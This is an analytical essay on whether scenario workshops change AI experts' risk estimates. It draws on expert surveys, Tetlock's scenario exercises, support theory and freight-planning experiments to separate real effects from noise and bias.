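# Do scenario workshops change experts' judgements about AI risk?

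## What a scenario workshop is and what counts as a changed judgement

A scenario describes a course of future events that its writer presents as possible, though not necessarily likely. In a scenario workshop, a facilitator leads people through reading, writing, discussing or acting out one or more scenarios. The method comes from corporate planning and closely resembles military wargaming. Researchers and policy groups now use it for artificial intelligence (AI), with stories in which, for example, a company's systems take over most of its research, a rival government reacts, and something goes wrong. Organisers often claim that people leave these workshops judging the risks of AI differently. The question here is whether that is true of AI researchers and forecasters, who have usually thought about the subject beforehand.

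The most important judgement for this purpose is the risk estimate, a stated probability that a defined harm will occur by a defined date. An example is "a 10% chance that AI causes more than a million deaths before 2031". A statement such as "I am more worried than I was" may be true and may matter, but it is not a risk estimate.

### From invitation to debrief

Workshops vary, but most follow a similar order. The organisers choose a question and a span of years, then invite a group that often mixes technical researchers with officials and company staff. Invitees decide for themselves whether to come, so participants tend to be people who already think the subject is worth a day of their time. Some organisers send background reading ahead. The facilitator explains the rules and describes the opening situation, and the participants work through events in stages, arguing about what would happen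 next or deciding what to do about it. In the debrief they discuss what surprised them, and organisers commonly ask whether anyone's views have changed. Organisers who want firmer evidence ask for risk estimates before and after the session.

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed the tools people use to think about where AI might lead, from novels to expert surveys to role-play. He warned that participatory workshops need a budget, skilled facilitation and time that experts are reluctant to give, and that gaps in a group's knowledge can slow or derail a role-play. Two sessions with the same script can therefore differ in who attends and how well someone runs them, so a result from one may not carry over to the other.

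Avin also distinguished tools that leave the audience passive from tools that give it an active part, which matters for what a workshop could change. A reader gets the same finished story as every other reader. A writer has to supply the steps between the present and the outcome, and may find that one is missing, which could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. In a tabletop exercise, a player takes the part of a laboratory head or a minister and makes decisions without knowing what the other players will do. This form seems the most likely to teach people something about how they would behave under pressure, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to change their probabilities by the same amount as an hour's reading.

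Scenario workshops might change judgements partly because some people give disaster a low probability when they can't think of how it would happen, and a scenario shows them a way. Participants also hear each other's reasons, whereas surveys, as Avin noted, record what people think but not why. He thought that none of these tools reliably predicts the future of AI, but that they can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing them. He also thought realistic role-plays were getting too little attention, and his chapter led to the development of one, Intelligence Rising. These are reasons to run workshops, but they don't show that workshops change estimates. Avin also complained that popular fiction can anchor people to extreme or implausible stories, and a well-made scenario might do the same.

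### How high and how scattered the estimates are

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from the rate of past ones, so governments and companies rely on experts' judgements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observed that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory measures. An afternoon workshop that raised an expert's estimate from 6% to 12% would move it past such a threshold.

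Their own Delphi study found that experts' current estimates are high. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about from a list of 24, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030). They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

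| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are the average beliefs of one panel of AI risk specialists. Some had put themselves forward, and as few as 34 rated some of the risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that such people may worry more than other experts do. The definition of the harm matters at least as much as who is on the panel. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, instead of one million, produced estimates for 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

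AI researchers more broadly also give high probabilities. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no date, so the answers are not quite risk estimates in the strict sense. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the answers from December 2024 had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

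*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the previous round, in 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. By the next round, the median had doubled, while the mean had risen by about two points. Anyone assessing whether experts "became more worried" has to choose a statistic first, and so does a workshop organiser.

### Four things that might change

A workshop could change a person's estimate of a risk, their uncertainty about that estimate, their ranking of different risks, or what they would do. People tend to conflate these when they say that an exercise "changed minds".

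The level is easy to mismeasure, even though it looks simplest, because wording alone can shift an answer by decades. When AI Impacts asked researchers by what year machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, their answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. The questions before and after a workshop therefore have to be identical, and even then participants may read them differently the second time. In the table, the same experts roughly halved their probabilities when they assumed some mitigation, although none of them had changed their minds. Similarly, someone who has just spent three hours in a story about an unregulated race may answer the second questionnaire as if that story were true. Her answer is then a conditional forecast, a probability on the assumption that the scenario comes true,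 and her view of the actual world may not have changed.

An expert's uncertainty can change even if her probability of catastrophe doesn't. Suppose she puts 10 of her 100 points on catastrophe both before and after a workshop, but afterwards moves 30 points from the middle of the scale and divides them between "minor" and "severe". She is now a good deal less sure what will happen. An expert's own uncertainty is also different from disagreement within a group. A workshop might bring everybody's central guess to 15% and leave each of them as unsure as before. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

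Rankings are also partly independent of the overall level of the estimates. If every estimate doubles, the order of the risks stays the same, and a person can reorder her priorities while the overall level barely changes. Rankings also depend on how the question is asked. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. Part of that gap may come from who answered, since all the experts named concerns but each rated severity only in their own areas. Still, a workshop that asked for top concerns beforehand and severity ratings afterwards could report a large reordering even if no one's priorities had changed.

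Of the four, action is the most loosely tied to judgements about risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and stays in his job because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both gave interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research and summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Policy views are also loosely tied to risk judgements. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in which about 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but only about 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. The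 survey is small and was run by a media outlet, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the gap is wide.

None of these changes shows that the new judgement is more accurate. An expert who goes from 5% to 15% may have moved towards the truth or away from it, and nobody will be able to check a forecast about extinction. Forecasts about nearer events can be checked. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues described, asked what length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A workshop study could include and score similar questions, but good scores would be only indirect evidence about the accuracy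 of forecasts of catastrophe.

### The effect of a workshop and the change that people observe

The effect of a workshop on a person is the difference between the estimate she gives after it and the estimate she would have given at that same moment had she not attended. Call her estimate before the workshop *B*, her estimate afterwards *W*, and the estimate she would have given without it *N*. The effect is *W* − *N*. What an organiser with two questionnaires can see is *W* − *B*, and

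*W* − *B* = (*W* − *N*) + (*N* − *B*).

The second bracket is everything that would have happened anyway. It includes outside news and the influence of being asked twice. People's answers also wobble for no particular reason, so in practice:

observed change = effect of the workshop + outside news + being asked twice + noise.

Major news can break between a workshop's two questionnaires. Organisers might, for example, have sent the first in late August 2026 and the second in late September. Between those dates, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher,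 said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A participant who raised her estimate that month might well have credited the workshop for a change that the news may have caused.

Asking people the same question twice affects their second answer in different ways. Some people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Others keep thinking about the question, or guess what the organisers hope to hear. Survey design can also have an effect. In the Delphi study, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in the later rounds, which saved effort but also made it easier to leave an answer unchanged than to revise it.

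The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) best illustrates how much estimates move without a workshop. The study, which included no workshop, asked the same AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) the same question twice, about nine months apart. They judged how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 a technology of the epoch. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but about a quarter of participants moved by more than a full point, 15% up and 11% down. The scale measures importance rather than danger, so these figures do not translate into risk estimates.

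Nobody can observe *N*, because a person cannot both attend a workshop and miss it. Researchers therefore usually use a comparison group of people who answer the same questions at the same times but do a different activity, or nothing, instead of the workshop. Their average change is an estimate of *N* − *B*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty experts attend a workshop, and their average estimate of some AI catastrophe rises from 12% to 17%. Twenty similar experts do not attend, and their average rises from 12% to 16%. With only the first group to go on, the organisers would report an increase of five percentage points. The comparison group suggests that four of those would have come anyway, and the estimated effect is one point:

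(17 − 12) − (16 − 12) = 5 − 4 = 1.

News might account for three of the four points and being asked twice for the other, or the split might be different. Comparing the groups doesn't reveal the split, but we don't need to know it as long as both groups lived through the same month and answered the same questionnaires.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the remaining percentage point. In a group of twenty, one person who goes from 10% to 30% raises the average by one point even if the other nineteen don't change their estimates. The two groups may also have differed from the start. If the people who signed up for the workshop were already more inclined to take bad news about AI seriously, the same headlines would have moved them further, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would leave a difference that the workshop didn't cause. Random assignment is the standard protection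 against this, but no published trial appears to have used it to test a scenario workshop on AI experts.

The subtraction can also reveal an effect that a before-and-after design would miss. Suppose the month's news had been reassuring, the comparison group had dropped from 12% to 8%, and the workshop group had stayed at 12%. Without a comparison group, the organisers would have seen no change and might have concluded that the workshop had no effect, when the estimated effect was four percentage points. The interpretation of that effect depends on what the comparison group did. If its members did nothing, the four points include any effect of spending a day thinking about AI. If they spent the day at lectures on the same subject, the four points are closer to the effect of the scenarios themselves.

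## Tetlock's scenario exercises with political experts

When the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with political experts, the probabilities they gave to a set of outcomes rose to a total well above 100%. The outcomes covered every possibility and no two could happen together, so the total should have been 100%. Outside news could have moved the estimate for any one outcome in either direction, but it can't justify that total, so the error is clear even without a comparison group.

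### Foxes, hedgehogs and the break-up of Canada

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) compared experts' predictions with those of well-informed lay people and with simple extrapolations from current trends. Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they thought, using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs know one big thing and fit events to it, while foxes know many little things, borrow from several traditions and improvise as events change. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that foxes often said "however" and "maybe" when explaining a forecast, while hedgehogs preferred "moreover".

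Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs overall, and they learned more from surprises. Bayes' theorem gives how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that surprised foxes shifted their estimates about 59% as far as the theorem required, and surprised hedgehogs about 19%. If the evidence should move someone from 30% to 50%, a typical fox would get to about 42% and a typical hedgehog to about 34%. Given that record, one would have expected foxes to handle scenarios well.

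Scenario consultants offered to reduce companies' overconfidence by having them imagine a wider range of futures than usual and build each one into a full story, including the forces that could bring it about. Tetlock tried the technique on his experts with two subjects, the possible disintegration of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. The experts then broke the general idea of a break-up into specific sequences of events, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta seeks closer ties with the United States. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely than before, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

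Caplan gives no total for Japan, and he doesn't report how many experts took part or how much their answers varied, so the 158% is better evidence that the error was large than of its exact size. Answering the same questions twice might make people a little careless about totals, but that is unlikely to add 58 percentage points by itself.

The total doesn't reveal which of the estimates were wrong. Here is how one expert might have arrived at it, with invented numbers:

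| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together and little changes | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| Canada stays together under a new constitution | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 38% | 24% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Dividing every figure by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, but it doesn't restore her original estimates. Her estimate of the chance that Quebec leaves has risen from 25% to 37%, and her estimate for a complete break-up has more than doubled, although she has seen no new evidence about Canada.

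If organisers of an AI workshop collected estimates in the 100-point format that Saeri and colleagues used in their Delphi study, the format would sensibly prevent the total from exceeding 100, but it would also hide the error that Tetlock found. The organisers would see only the last column of the table, and the shift would look like a considered change of mind.

Tetlock's experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. I give this less weight than the faulty totals, because two countries are a small sample and an event that didn't happen wasn't necessarily unlikely. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had thought secession fairly likely could say that she was nearly right. CXO Advisory's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book lists this "close call" defence among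 those that experts offered for failed forecasts, along with bad luck and being off on timing. But the 158% total would be a mistake however Canada's history had turned out.

Foxes who specialised in the subject went furthest wrong. Scoffing at the odder hypotheticals protected hedgehogs. The trait that had helped foxes with real evidence seems to have hurt them here. An expert should change her estimate after surprising news, because it is evidence, but not after making up a story, unless telling it makes her notice something she had overlooked.

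Tetlock's finding is a reason to think a scenario could influence AI researchers, even though they have usually thought about the subject already. Specialists on Canada had presumably been thinking about Quebec's secession for years, and the open-minded ones among them were the most affected.

### Why imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. But an event can also come to mind easily because someone has just spent time imagining it.

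Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make people think it more likely. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event had this effect, and psychologists had attributed it to the causal connections people created while explaining. Carroll suspected that the event had become easier to imagine. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, he drew on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's idea that imagining an object and seeing it involve similar mental processes. In the first of two experiments, some of the 97 undergraduates imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Imagining a candidate's victory made people judge it more likely.

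Carroll compared people who had imagined different winners of the same election, so news from the campaign can't easily explain the difference. His participants were students, and experts might have firmer opinions. But experts can also imagine a scenario in more detail than students can. A specialist picturing the breakup of Canada can fill in the provincial premiers, the debts and the border disputes. This may be why Tetlock's foxes were swayed by scenarios despite their knowledge.

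If Carroll was right, reading a scenario attentively could be enough to change a participant's estimate, even if she doesn't write it or act it out. Before a workshop, "AI catastrophe" might be an abstraction to her, with few examples coming to mind. During the session she would picture a particular laboratory, a particular failure and the people who miss it. When she filled in the second questionnaire, she would recall those pictures easily and take the ease as a sign that the event is likely. She would have given no such attention to the futures in which nothing much goes wrong. As Tetlock wrote of this part of the problem, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

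In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a policy paper on using fictional scenarios to anticipate AI-driven conflict, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warned that people tend to find a story likelier when it contains more events that fit their view of the world. But each added event can only reduce the chance that the whole story comes true. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a 33% chance of happening as told, and with ten such steps the chance is 11%. Readers may not notice this, because each step seems probable when they reach it.

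Montgomery and Nelson also expected frightening scenarios to have a separate effect, because frightened people tend to confuse what could happen with what probably will. They based this prediction on general research on fear and didn't test it on AI experts in their paper.

### Splitting one event into several

Ease of imagination explains why a single outcome might rise. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which also explains why the total can go wrong. The central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. A person's probability for *A*, when the alternative is *B*, is

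*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* stands for support. Now suppose that *A* can happen in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, which exclude each other. Then

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Naming the two ways reminds people of evidence that the general description didn't bring to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole, and often more. As a result, people tend to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole, which is called subadditivity.

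To see what this could do in a workshop, take an expert who starts with a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe. We can give "catastrophe" a support of 10 and "no catastrophe" a support of 90, so that 10/(10 + 90) = 10%. All the numbers here are invented. The facilitator then splits the catastrophe into three routes that don't overlap, and the expert judges each one separately against everything else that might happen:

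| Route to catastrophe | Support for this route | Support for everything else | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control | 6 | 94 | 6% |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| AI sets off a war between major powers | 4 | 96 | 4% |
| Total | | | 15% |

An hour ago, she gave the same catastrophe a 10% chance. If it could also happen by other routes, her error is even larger, because her probabilities for these three should then add up to less than 10%.

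The facilitator might instead ask for a single probability that a catastrophe happens by any of the three routes. Their combined support is 15, so her answer is 15/(15 + 90), or about 14%. If the list of routes is complete, this question is logically equivalent to the one she answered at the start, but the longer wording raises her answer by four percentage points.

The same thing happens when people unpack good futures. Suppose the facilitator also splits "no catastrophe" into several safe outcomes, such as regulation working, progress stalling or engineers solving the safety problems. If this raises the support for safety by half as well, from 90 to 135, the expert's answer is 15/(15 + 135), which is 10% again. If the facilitator unpacks only the safe futures, the answer is 10/(10 + 135), or about 7%. So if support theory is right, organisers could raise, lower or preserve the average estimate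 by choosing which futures to describe in detail. A workshop whose stories all end badly would probably raise estimates of risk even if the stories contained no new information.

Tetlock's experts rated every outcome as more likely after the scenario exercises, which suggests that they judged each one separately and never weighed them against each other. To avoid this, they would have needed both to cover good and bad futures equally and to make their estimates add up to a fixed total.

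### When considering alternatives lowers confidence

Other research suggests the opposite. People who make a prediction tend to dwell on one outcome, and the longer they dwell on it, the surer they become. In 1995 the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman studied whether having people explain a different outcome could counter this. According to the website Global Cognition, they had students predict an outcome and then explain an alternative. This usually made the students less attached to their first answer, because they saw that the result was less predictable than they had thought. But when the students didn't find the alternative remotely plausible, they became even more confident in their original prediction.

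Hirt and Markman's result is consistent with Carroll's and Tetlock's. In Carroll's experiment, imagining an outcome made people judge it more likely, while in Hirt and Markman's, imagining an alternative made people judge the favourite less likely. When only two outcomes are possible, these are the same change. The expert in the example above started with a 10% chance of catastrophe, so she was 90% confident of avoiding one. After unpacking the three routes, she is about 86% confident. A scenario consultant could say that the workshop reduced her overconfidence, and a critic could say that it inflated her fear. To know who is right, we would have to know whether 90% was too high to begin with.

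The predictions differ when there are more than two outcomes. Someone who starts with one strong expectation, considers a plausible alternative and has to divide 100% between them should become less sure of her original expectation. Someone who already thinks several outcomes are possible, and who then imagines each in detail and judges it separately, should give every outcome a higher probability. Foxes are more likely to be in the second group, which fits what Tetlock found.

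The remedy should help hedgehogs most, since they have a single strong expectation. But they are also the most likely to find the alternative absurd, and Hirt and Markman's students became more confident when that happened. A workshop on AI could have the same problem. Montgomery and Nelson used the example of the "paperclip apocalypse", in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips ends up exterminating humanity, and called it extraordinarily implausible. A researcher who agrees with them might leave a workshop built around that story with a lower estimate of AI risk, while a colleague who finds the story convincing leaves with a higher one. The group's average might not change, and an organiser who looked only at the average would conclude that the workshop had no effect.

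### Do scenarios inflate estimates or correct them?

Defenders of scenarios argue that experts' starting estimates are often too low because the experts have ignored a real possibility, so a rise in the estimate is a correction. Tetlock, who later co-led long debates among AI forecasters, has some sympathy with this argument. Wharton Executive Education's *Taboo Scenarios* (2011) describes an article he wrote with Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in scenario planning, about disasters that organisations failed to see coming because their members would not discuss the worst case. One of Schoemaker's examples was the evidence that the space shuttle's O-rings, a type of seal, could fail. Montgomery and Nelson made a related point about the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FBI and the aviation regulator had received warnings that someone might use aircraft as weapons but didn't act on them because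 they found the plot highly unlikely. People tend to round very small probabilities down to zero and stop thinking about them.

These cases show that experts sometimes neglect dangers that turn out to be real. They are weaker evidence that scenarios would improve experts' estimates in general, because people who write about such cases already know which disaster occurred. They rarely write about the many alarming possibilities that an organisation ignored and that never happened.

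The shuttle is also an odd example to support the case for imagination, since by Schoemaker's own account there was plenty of evidence that people were unwilling to confront. A workshop could help with that. An engineer who wouldn't raise a doubt in a normal meeting might raise it when a facilitator asks everyone to describe a disaster, and the others would then be right to change their estimates, because they would have learned a fact. Even so, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026), which Schoemaker co-wrote, acknowledges that many organisations fail to absorb what they learn from scenarios or to use it in their strategic decisions.

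If Tetlock's experts had been correcting an oversight, as the defence claims, they should have raised the probability of the outcome they had neglected and lowered others to make room for it, but they raised them all. The specialists had the least reason to have overlooked anything about Canada or Japan, so their estimates should have changed least, yet the foxes among them changed theirs most. Correcting an oversight should also have made the forecasts more accurate, but they became less accurate, though two countries provide only limited evidence. On this evidence, most of the change in these exercises was inflation of the probabilities.

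The experts' original estimates may still have been wrong. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 3%, an expert has rounded it down to zero, and a scenario persuades her to say 10%. The scenario made her consider a risk she was wrong to ignore, as the defenders would say, but it also made her overestimate that risk, as Tetlock would say, and her error grew from three percentage points to seven.

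Whether it is safer to overestimate a disaster than to ignore it depends on what the precautions cost. Imagine a hundred possible disasters, each with a 3% chance of happening, so that about three of them will. Each would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution against any one of them would prevent it entirely. A planner who rounds every chance down to zero takes no precautions and loses about 300 units. A planner who puts every chance at 10% takes precautions against all hundred. If each precaution costs one unit, he spends 100 units to avoid losing 300. If each costs five, he spends 500, and would have done better to take no precautions. Montgomery and Nelson gave a real example of such overreaction, the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. It contributed to hypervigilance about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.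 For a disaster as large as human extinction, even costly precautions could be worthwhile at 3%, but then there is no need to inflate the estimate.

Tetlock's later work suggests that he thought scenarios could be useful if they were used with discipline. In a forecasting tournament that ran after the book, he and his colleagues trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development, for less than an hour a year. Collins's *Better forecasting* says the scenario training covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, but also taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Tetlock's earlier experts had broken this rule. In a 2015 discussion at Edge, Tetlock compared good forecasting to riding a bicycle, because overcorrecting one error leads to the opposite one. People who saw big crowds in Moscow in early 2012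 and thought Putin was finished had overreacted to the evidence, but it is just as possible to underreact.

The defence may be stronger for AI than it was for Canada. Established countries seldom break up, so an expert who knew nothing else about Canada could have correctly predicted that it would stay together. AI has no comparable record. In 2020 Montgomery and Nelson advised against scenarios that relied on machine learning approaches that didn't yet exist. Anyone who had followed that advice strictly would probably have rejected a story in which AI systems could do the three-hour software tasks that METR measured in 2026. In a field that changes this quickly, working through a scenario may lead an expert to a sound conclusion that she hadn't reached before. But people without a record to consult also have to rely more on what they can easily imagine, so AI experts may be more exposed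 than Tetlock's were to the error he found.

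## Scenario planning experiments with managers and planners

Tetlock asked his experts how likely various events were. Companies and public agencies mostly use scenarios to decide what to build, buy or fund, so researchers who study that use have measured which options people recommend and how confident they are in their recommendations, which are not estimates of risk. People's recommendations can change without their confidence changing, and vice versa.

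Much of the evidence for scenario planning is anecdotal. For example, senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four futures, and one of them, a deregulated global marketplace, convinced them to invest in retail locations. In 2001, UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., which had more than 3,500 shops. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) described this case in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* and noted that hardly anyone had tested whether scenarios affect executives' judgement. They tested this themselves with people who planned or used America's freight network.

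### Field experiments on freight investments

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three one-day workshops at the Washington State Department of Transportation, an ocean port and the US Department of Transportation. The hosts handpicked the participants, who included transport executives, carrier owners and government planners, and told them their answers would inform the agency's long-range plans.

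The researchers wrote four scenarios set in 2037, each with a 12-page brochure and a five-minute video of a fictional newscast. A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire about possible investments, such as highways and ports, and then received one scenario to read. The researchers assigned the scenarios by stratified random sampling, drawing at random within each type of organisation so that every scenario had a similar mix of experts.

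In the morning, the 10 to 15 experts with the same scenario discussed it together. Each of them divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, vetoed between one and three as wasteful, and showed the votes with poker chips. They then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, everybody watched all the newscasts and heard how the other groups had voted and why, and they later answered the questionnaire a third time. The table compares the first answers with the third:

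| Workshop and measure | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State: judgements at the highest confidence | 158 of 343 | 157 of 343 |
| Washington State: recommendations to invest | 274 of 343 | 249 of 343 |
| Ocean port: average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| US Department of Transportation: choices of the least flexible option | 229 of 351 | 176 of 351 |
| US Department of Transportation: choices of the second most flexible option | 43 of 351 | 81 of 351 |

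Overall confidence barely changed at the two workshops that measured it, but individual answers changed a lot. In Washington, the experts' confidence changed in 161 of the 343 cases, falling from the highest level in 51 and rising to it in 50. For example, five experts became less keen on western Washington's cargo airports, and six became certain that the state should invest in the Columbia and Snake river waterways.

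The workshops had no comparison group because the agencies wanted to use the experts' evaluations in their planning. This makes the 161 changes hard to interpret. Experts' confidence rose about as often as it fell, as it would if their answers varied at random. The share of recommendations to invest fell from 80% to 73%, which is harder to explain by chance because random changes should mostly cancel out. Outside news or second thoughts could still have caused the fall.

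At the US Department of Transportation, the experts chose among four ways of funding each type of infrastructure. The least flexible was to pay for specific projects immediately, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and choose the projects later. After the experts had considered several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. However, the questionnaire told them how flexible each option was, and after a day spent on several different futures they could probably guess which answer the organisers would welcome. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, but the statistical test treated the pairs as independent, so the reported significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence.

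The morning sessions give better evidence that the content of a scenario matters. At the port, 288 of 404 judgements had changed by the end of the morning, and 47% of those changes favoured the investment. That share was 63% when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario and 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Scenarios were assigned at random, and news about freight that week would have reached every group.

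This result is partly circular, though. The experts whose judgements changed had also cast the votes that classed an investment as useful or wasteful. An expert who had come to like a rail line for any reason would probably have given it points and recommended it minutes later. The experts may also have been answering on the assumption that their assigned future would happen. Even so, organisers of an AI workshop that uses a single story should expect the direction of any change to depend on the story they pick.

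The experts who were surest beforehand changed least. In Washington, 36% of the judgements made with the highest confidence changed after one scenario, compared with 56% of all judgements. At the port, the figures were 37% and 71%. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledged that the scale may explain some of this, since an expert who already supports an investment with complete confidence can't become more favourable. They also suggested that people discount a story that contradicts a firm belief. If so, an AI workshop would mostly affect undecided participants and do little to change the views of experts who are certain that AI is harmless or that it is lethal.

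### Uncertainty ranges and framing

Earlier experiments used students, and their results conflict on whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, and give a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population 50 years ahead. Those who had read scenarios were more confident than a comparison group. Phadnis and colleagues, who reviewed both experiments, pointed out that Schoemaker had no comparison group and that his students knew more about what they were forecasting than the undergraduates did. Either difference might explain why the results conflict.

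A wider range can raise a risk estimate even if the central forecast stays the same. Suppose an expert expects AI-enabled fraud to cost $20 billion a year by 2030, with a 90% range of $10 billion to $30 billion. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, she gives losses above $35 billion a probability of about 0.7%. After a workshop, she still expects $20 billion, but her range widens to $5 billion to $35 billion. She now gives losses above $35 billion a probability of 5%, about seven times as high as before.

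Schoemaker thought that scenarios widened the ranges by using one bias to offset another. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. They are also prone to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a story more likely as it gains detail, which Montgomery and Nelson warned about. A good story about an extreme outcome can therefore lead them to widen their ranges to include it. This remedy relies on the same kind of inflated probabilities that Tetlock found in his exercises. The two biases may not cancel out exactly, so people might end up with ranges that are too wide.

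Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, reported that they could not replicate Schoemaker's finding in a similar experiment. They counted the freight workshops as another failed replication. I give the freight workshops less weight because those experts rated their confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation and never gave a range. Still, Schoemaker's finding is one uncontrolled result with MBA students that a later team couldn't reproduce, so it is a weak reason to expect AI experts to become less sure after a workshop.

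Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might accept a plan that "saves 80 of 100 jobs" but reject the same plan when it is described as one that "cuts 20 of 100 jobs". In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

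Scenarios would complicate a before-and-after comparison if they also made people less sensitive to the wording of probability questions. Suppose wording that emphasises deaths raises an expert's answer by four percentage points before a workshop and by only one point afterwards. Her recorded estimate would then fall by three points, even though her view of the danger hadn't changed.

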